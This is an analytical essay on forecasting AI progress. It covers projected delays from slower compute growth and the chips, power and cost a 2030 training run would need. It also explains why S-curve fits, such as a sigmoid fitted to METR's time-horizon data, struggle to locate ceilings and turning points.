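To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms barely change with size. Straight lines with one common slope fitted the 30 data points well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The trend flattened somewhat at the top, but less so after they adjusted for models with an inefficient balance of size and data. The evidence covers only two families, and the researchers don't consider it decisive.

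The model takes its slowdown from OpenAI's spending forecast, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In that forecast, spending grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. The model extends the 2029–2030 growth rate to all later years and continues the 2018–2025 trend in FLOP per dollar. Under these assumptions, an AI system reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

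Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone that the old trend would have reached in 2029 arrives one year late, and one due in 2032 arrives four years late. Diminishing returns to compute lengthen the delays. In a version where γ falls as compute rises, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

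The projected delays depend heavily on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cut time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but they did not add AI researchers. METR later tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If METR is right, the ratio of time horizon growth to compute growth has already changed, and the delays could be shorter.

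The model also began from time horizons that doubled every seven months, while METR's corrected estimate for the period after 2023 is about four months. The slowdown in OpenAI's forecast is still more than a year away, so nobody can test the delays yet. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, which gives some support for tracking all research compute instead of only the final run. But this doesn't establish whether total research compute and final-run compute will keep growing together.

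### What the trend would require by 2030

Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that growth in compute, power and cost appears set to continue through 2030. If training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4, a training run in January 2030 would use 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Growth of 4x a year would give 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and 6x would give 1.6 × 10³⁰. Epoch's 2022 projection for 2030 was about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The table scales up Epoch's estimates for Grok 4 to a run of 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It assumes that the run lasts nine months, about the longest that makes sense, and that cost keeps growing at the current 3.5x a year. It also assumes that energy efficiency improves 1.34x a year, a figure that Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

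| Resource | Needed for the run | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 53 million H100 equivalents | 3.7 million at the largest site planned for January 2028 |
| Average power | 18 gigawatts | About 1 gigawatt at today's largest sites |
| Cost | $140 billion | About $40 billion a year for all of Anthropic's compute |

The world should have enough chips, but one developer would need a very large share of them. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 16 million H100 equivalents by the third quarter of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5x a year, the 53 million needed for the run would be about an eighth of it in spring 2029, when the run would start. Developers also need chips to serve their users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

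Power and construction look harder. A developer would have to train one model across about 14 sites, each as large as the biggest one planned for 2028. Lower precision could roughly halve the number of chips and the power needed. Slower growth of 4x a year would reduce the power even more, from 18 gigawatts to about 7. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so construction of most of the sites would have to begin by spring 2027. Edelman and Ho, whom Whitfill and colleagues cite, argued in 2025 that increasing lead times will slow compute growth.

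Lead times could matter well before 2030. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have enough compute for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, the whole site could supply about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. That is enough to keep record training compute growing 4x a year until autumn 2028, but only half of what 5x annual growth would require by then.

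Funding has kept up so far, with capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupling since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier Epoch AI projection. But the cost of the largest run is approaching the two limits Carey set in 2018, $20 billion and $200 billion. If it keeps growing 3.5x a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it will pass the first in mid-2028 and the second in the spring of 2030. The lower limit is now within a company's reach, since it is about half of what Anthropic spends on compute in a year. The higher limit would no longer be 1% of US GDP, because the economy has grown since 2018, but it would still be close to the share NASA took during the Apollo program, about 0.5%.

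## Where do S-curve models fail?

Cotra chose her ceilings largely by judgement. A forecaster can instead estimate both the ceiling and the date of the slowdown by fitting an S-curve to past data. This rarely works while growth is still fast, because data from that period contain very little information about the ceiling.

### What early data leave open

The most common S-curve is the logistic:

y(t) = K ÷ (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

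K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate on a log scale, and t₀ is the turning point, where y is half of K. Long before the turning point, the exponential in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters. The curve is then approximately

y(t) ≈ K·exp(−r·t₀) × exp(r·t)

This is an ordinary exponential that starts from K·exp(−r·t₀). Early data can determine r and the starting value, but not the ceiling K and the turning point t₀ separately. Raising K tenfold and delaying t₀ by ln 10 ÷ r leaves the starting value unchanged. Both logistic curves in the table have r = 1 and a starting value of about 1.01.

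| Time | K = 100, t₀ = 4.6 | K = 1,000, t₀ = 6.9 | Pure exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.73 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 6.91 | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 4 | 35 | 52 | 55 |
| 6 | 80 | 289 | 403 |
| 8 | 97 | 750 | 2,981 |

The two logistic curves differ by less than 7% at time 2 and nearly eightfold at time 8. Estimates of training compute are often wrong by a factor of two. With errors that large, a single measurement could not distinguish the curves until about time 4.8. By then the lower curve has passed its turning point.

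To estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve from early data, a forecaster has to detect a small slowdown in growth. The curve's relative growth rate is r(1 − y/K), where r is the initial rate, y is the current level and K is the ceiling. Growth has therefore slowed by only 1% when the curve reaches 1% of its ceiling, and by 10% when it reaches 10%. Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth over 27 months ranged from 1.5x to 11.8x a year, so a 10% change would have been too small to detect.

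Three exact data points determine all three parameters of a true logistic curve, so perfect data would solve this problem. But the forum essay *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* argues that the harder problem is the form of the damping term, the part of the equation that slows growth. In a logistic curve, damping rises from the start in proportion to y/K, the current value divided by the ceiling. In other processes, damping may be absent at first and set in later for unrelated reasons, so even perfect early data would not reveal it.

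The essay's example is the adoption of a new product. The first buyers are enthusiasts, and if the majority behaves differently, forecasters can't use early sales to predict when growth will slow. A budget limit on AI training could be just as hard to predict from earlier spending. Spending might triple every year without any sign of strain until investors refuse to pay for the next cluster.

### How much of the curve is enough

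Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, tested this with simulated data. He knew the data came from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and wanted to recover only the ceiling. He drew 16 random times from a chosen range, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the curve's values at those times, and ran a standard fitting program.

| Data end at | Share of ceiling reached | Fitted ceiling (true value 1) |
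|---|---|---|
| Time −2 | 12% | Program found no solution |
| Time 0, the turning point | 50% | Program found no solution |
| Time 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| Time 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

When the data stopped at or before the turning point, adding more points did not help the program find a solution. A commenter on Cook's post tried a Bayesian fit with 10,000 observations from the first range. The fit estimated the growth rate well, at 0.91 to 1.01 (the true value was 1), but still couldn't determine the ceiling.

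Cook's test makes the early part of the curve especially hard to fit because his noise is the same size everywhere. At time −5 the curve is only at 0.007, far below the noise of 0.05. Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis got more encouraging results from a larger study of about 35,000 simulated fits. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis 1994) gives the rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be below 20% with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis 2007) repeats the rule with 95% confidence.

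Estimates of the ceiling quickly become more accurate as more of the curve becomes visible. The next table gives approximate results for an invented logistic series with r = 1. Observations start when the series is at 0.7% of its ceiling and come every half unit of time, each with a typical error of 10%.

| Share of ceiling reached | Observations so far | 90% interval for the ceiling: within a factor of |
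|---|---|---|
| 12% | 7 | about 60 |
| 27% | 9 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 11 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 13 | 1.25 |
| 88% | 15 | 1.15 |

At the halfway point, the fitted ceiling could be about 60% too high or nearly 40% too low, which is a factor of about 1.6 either way. Four times as many observations would halve the error on a log scale and reduce that factor to 1.26, which is closer to the rule of thumb. AI data are much noisier. With typical errors of a factor of two instead of 10%, a forecaster would need nearly 50 times as many observations for the same accuracy.

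S-curve forecasts may also tend to be too low. Modis had fitted at least 15,000 S-curves to historical data by 2007, and he warned that fitting programs generally flatten the curve as early and as low as possible, especially when the data are noisy. To compensate, he fitted each series several times with different weights on the data points and kept the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later. He considered this bad luck, since the error was within the range he expected.

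### Ceilings that were too low, and new curves

Modis also fitted S-curves to Microsoft's revenue in two ways, which gave very different forecasts. A curve fitted to inflation-adjusted quarterly revenue levels off at a high plateau. A curve fitted to cumulative revenue (the company's total to date) implies that quarterly revenue peaks when the curve is half complete and then declines. Modis preferred the second fit and thought Microsoft might be about halfway, which would have put its peak near 2007. But annual revenue rose from about $51 billion in 2007 to more than $280 billion in 2025, far more than inflation can explain.

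Modis had made one exception, for a change so great that Microsoft became in effect a different species. Cloud computing may count as such a change. If it does, his curve could have been roughly right for the old business, and the forecast failed because a second curve began. Otherwise, he put the ceiling too low. It is hard to tell afterwards which of these happened. More data on software licences would have improved the estimate of the first ceiling, but it could not have revealed the size of a cloud business that hardly existed yet.

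Modis argued that new products don't make S-curves useless, because the fitted curve already allows for them. When marketers asked what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often this had happened during the period covered by the data, and they always said many times. His argument is reasonable for frequent events but much weaker for AI, where the *Origin of Algorithmic Progress* paper attributed most of the efficiency gain in 11 years to two changes. There is little reason to think that a curve fitted to so few large innovations already accounts for the next one.

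### Bends that come from the metric

A curve can also level off because the scale has an upper limit. If a model's ability rises steadily by one unit a year, and its test score is a logistic function of the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty, the score will level off near the maximum even though ability keeps rising at the same rate.

| Year | Ability relative to the test's difficulty | Score | Gain since the previous year |
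|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

An S-curve would forecast these scores perfectly. But ability rose at the same pace throughout, so an analyst who took the smaller gains after year 3 as a slowdown in AI progress would be wrong.

METR's time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR fits a logistic curve to each AI system's chance of success on tasks of different lengths, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. When a system succeeds at nearly every task, the results cover only one end of the curve, so the 50% point has to be extrapolated, much like the ceiling in Cook's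 test. A chart of measured horizons could therefore flatten near 16 hours even if AI systems kept improving at the same rate.

Changing a test can also change the measured trend. When METR (2026) switched to a new set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The measured improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 therefore became 2.4 or 3.6 times as large, depending on the version of GPT-4. Combining old scores for early models with new scores for later ones would show an acceleration caused partly by the change in tasks.

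### A stack of S-curves

Many S-curves in a row can look like one exponential. For example, a technology might go through successive generations, each following its own logistic curve, with a ceiling ten times higher than the last and a turning point four years later. Each generation would grow 2.7x a year at first and then level off, but their total would grow tenfold every four years, or 1.78x a year on average. The table shows yearly growth in the total around one generation's turning point, with and without further generations to come.

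| Years from this generation's turning point | Growth if more generations follow | Growth if this is the last |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to −2 | 1.74x | 1.66x |
| −2 to −1 | 1.84x | 1.72x |
| −1 to 0 | 1.82x | 1.62x |
| 0 to 1 | 1.72x | 1.38x |
| 1 to 2 | 1.74x | 1.18x |
| 2 to 3 | 1.84x | 1.07x |

While new generations arrive on time, the growth rate stays between 1.72x and 1.84x, and few data series are precise enough to show such small fluctuations. If no new generation arrives, growth stays near its usual pace until the last turning point, then falls to 1.18x within two years. A long record of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence that another generation is coming.

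Forecasters who extend the exponential assume that new generations will keep arriving, while those who fit a single S-curve assume that none will. The step-and-wait model of Sood and colleagues is an intermediate case in which improvements continue, but with waits between them.

### The sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues applied these ideas to AI by fitting an S-curve to the 15 best models in METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's turning point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. METR had reported that an S-curve fitted to its time horizons had a turning point far in the future.

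This result depends heavily on the scale used for fitting. METR fitted a line to the logarithm of the time horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the time horizon itself. Their method gives a ten-minute error the same weight for GPT-2, which could handle tasks of a few seconds, as for GPT-5, which could handle tasks of more than two hours. The newest models therefore largely determine the fit.

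The sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But the sigmoid was fitted to minimise this error and the exponential was not. The ranking could easily be reversed on a log scale. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in such different ways isn't fair, and that they tested every curve on the data they used to fit it.

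They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a time horizon is the product of base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, and the boost from training a model to reason:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. If both terms follow S-curves, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, scaling drove the early growth, and when its contribution levelled off, gains from reasoning hid the slowdown. Versions with exponential or more flexible curves for the two terms fitted worse.

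A theorem in the paper covers the case where k S-curves multiply one another and their turning points are evenly spaced. Before the first turning point, every factor grows exponentially, so the product grows k times as fast on a log scale as one factor alone. At each turning point, one factor stops growing. With three factors, the growth rate falls from three units to two, then one, then zero. Because growth only slows, the simplified theorem cannot explain why AI progress accelerated in 2024. The full model can, because its reasoning term adds almost nothing until reasoning training begins and then rises rapidly.

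Ge and colleagues wrote that data alone generally can't rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth, and that they considered both plausible. In their view, the forecast depends on whether developers will find another breakthrough as important as reasoning, and judging that requires knowledge of the field.

### The test since then

The paper doesn't state the simple sigmoid's ceiling, but the curve's turning point gives a rough upper limit. METR's new estimate for GPT-5 is 214 minutes, 55% above the old one, so the old estimate was about 138 minutes. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the turning point, and a logistic curve is above half its ceiling past that point. Since the curve passes close to the data, its ceiling can't be much more than 4.6 hours, twice the old estimate.

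Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last model in the paper's data, was already above the 4.6-hour ceiling. Its time horizon on METR's new test is about 5.3 hours, 11% above the old estimate, which was therefore about 4.8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours on the new test. If the new test inflated its result as much as GPT-5's, its horizon on the old test would still be 7.7 hours. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the point where its measurements become unreliable. The model's true horizon may be much longer, but the lower bound is enough to reject a ceiling of 4.6 hours.

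The model with base ability and reasoning is harder to judge because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Both projections were too low for early 2026. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, GPT-5's 138-minute horizon would have grown to roughly four hours by February 2026, well below Claude Opus 4.6's on either version of the test. The projections diverge only after July, when the model with reasoning predicts a plateau, and METR's current tasks can't reliably measure the horizons that would distinguish them.

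These results are evidence against one particular S-curve, but not against an eventual slowdown in growth. A new sigmoid fitted to the longer series could have a higher ceiling and a later turning point, but a method that has to move its ceiling whenever a new model appears isn't much use for forecasting. Growth could still slow, for instance once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute, as *METR Time Horizons* expects.

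### A ceiling from physics

A forecaster can derive the ceiling from physical limits instead of estimating it from the trend. *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022) does this for graphics processors. It uses data on 1,948 chips from 2006 to 2021 and finds that transistor size and the number of cores explain almost all of their progress.

1. Transistors keep shrinking at their old pace until they reach a physical limit. The forecast draws this limit at random in each simulation, with a minimum of 0.7 nanometers and most of the probability below 3 nanometers.
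2. The number of cores keeps growing until each core has as few transistors as it can work with. The lowest number in the data was 600,000 per core, or about 2.4 million for chips used in machine learning.
3. A fitted formula converts transistor size and core count into computing speed.

In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and performance stops growing around 2033. The range for the plateau is 2027 to 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Epoch AI had also tried fitting the historical data with curves that bend, but none did noticeably better than an exponential, so the plateau comes entirely from the assumptions about physics.

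The forecast covers calculations with 32-bit numbers (FP32) and excludes tensor cores, the parts of a chip that specialise in the matrix multiplications used in AI. Nvidia rates its H100 at 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP per second on this measure, and its RTX 5090, a gaming chip from 2025, at about 1.05 × 10¹⁴. The best chips have therefore reached the bottom of the predicted range, roughly two years before the earliest plateau date. If FP32 speed keeps growing about 1.35x a year, it will reach the top of the range in about 2032. This is consistent with the forecast so far, but the forecast can't be properly tested until transistors stop shrinking.

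AI developers, however, have already passed this ceiling by changing the kind of calculation. With its tensor cores and 8-bit numbers, the H100 reaches about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, twice the forecast's upper limit and 30 times its own FP32 speed. This doesn't contradict the forecast, which applies only to FP32, but 10¹⁵ would have been wrong as a limit on AI chips from the start. The forecast also leaves out 3D-stacked chips and entirely different kinds of hardware. The limit on transistor size still matters for AI, because 8-bit performance also loses a source of growth once transistors stop shrinking.

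The forecast overstates the final price-performance. Its range of 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar assumes constant prices and three years of use. A chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs about 10²² operations in three years, so that range would be right only if each chip cost a dollar. At $10,000 a chip, the range is 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar.

### Where the ceiling is known

S-curves work much better when the ceiling is known and doesn't have to be estimated from the data. Test scores can't exceed 100%, which leaves only r and t₀ to estimate. If the best model scores 10% on a test this year and 20% next year, the odds of a correct answer rise 2.25-fold, from 1/9 to 1/4. If the odds keep growing at that rate, the score will pass 50% about 2.7 years after the first measurement and 90% after about 5.4 years.

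Even on a test, the ceiling may be lower than it looks. If wrong answer keys for a fifth of the questions cap scores at 80%, the same two results imply a score of about 75% after 5.4 years. Random guessing gives 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so the curve has to start there instead of at zero. The forecast applies only to that test, because an AI model can keep improving after its score has reached the limit.

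Adoption is similar when the number of potential users is known. The main example in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* is an epidemic, which can't infect more people than the population contains. Sometimes a tighter estimate is possible. If people mix at random and each infected person would infect three others in a population without immunity, new infections start to fall once two thirds of the population are immune.

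The turning point is still uncertain, but knowing the ceiling helps to estimate it. The essay suggests extending the early exponential to the ceiling and then guessing how far the real curve will lag behind it. A logistic curve is halfway to the ceiling at almost exactly the moment the exponential reaches it. For example, if 1% of households own a product and ownership is doubling every year, the exponential reaches 100% after 6.6 years, when the logistic reaches 50%. The halfway point comes later if the majority is slower to buy than the early enthusiasts.

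Even a rough estimate of the ceiling K can help date the turning point of a fast-growing quantity, because a tenfold change in K moves that date by ln 10 ÷ r, which shrinks as the growth rate r rises.

| Yearly growth | Example | Shift in the turning point if the ceiling is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | Training compute of frontier language models | 1.4 years |
| 3.5x | Cost of the largest training runs | 1.8 years |
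| 1.49x | Price-performance of AI chips | 5.8 years |

If spending keeps growing 3.5x a year until a limit starts to slow it, a forecaster who knows that limit only to within a factor of ten can still predict when growth will slow to within about two years. The level after the slowdown remains uncertain by the full factor of ten. Growth can also stop well before spending reaches the limit, as Carey's forecast showed.
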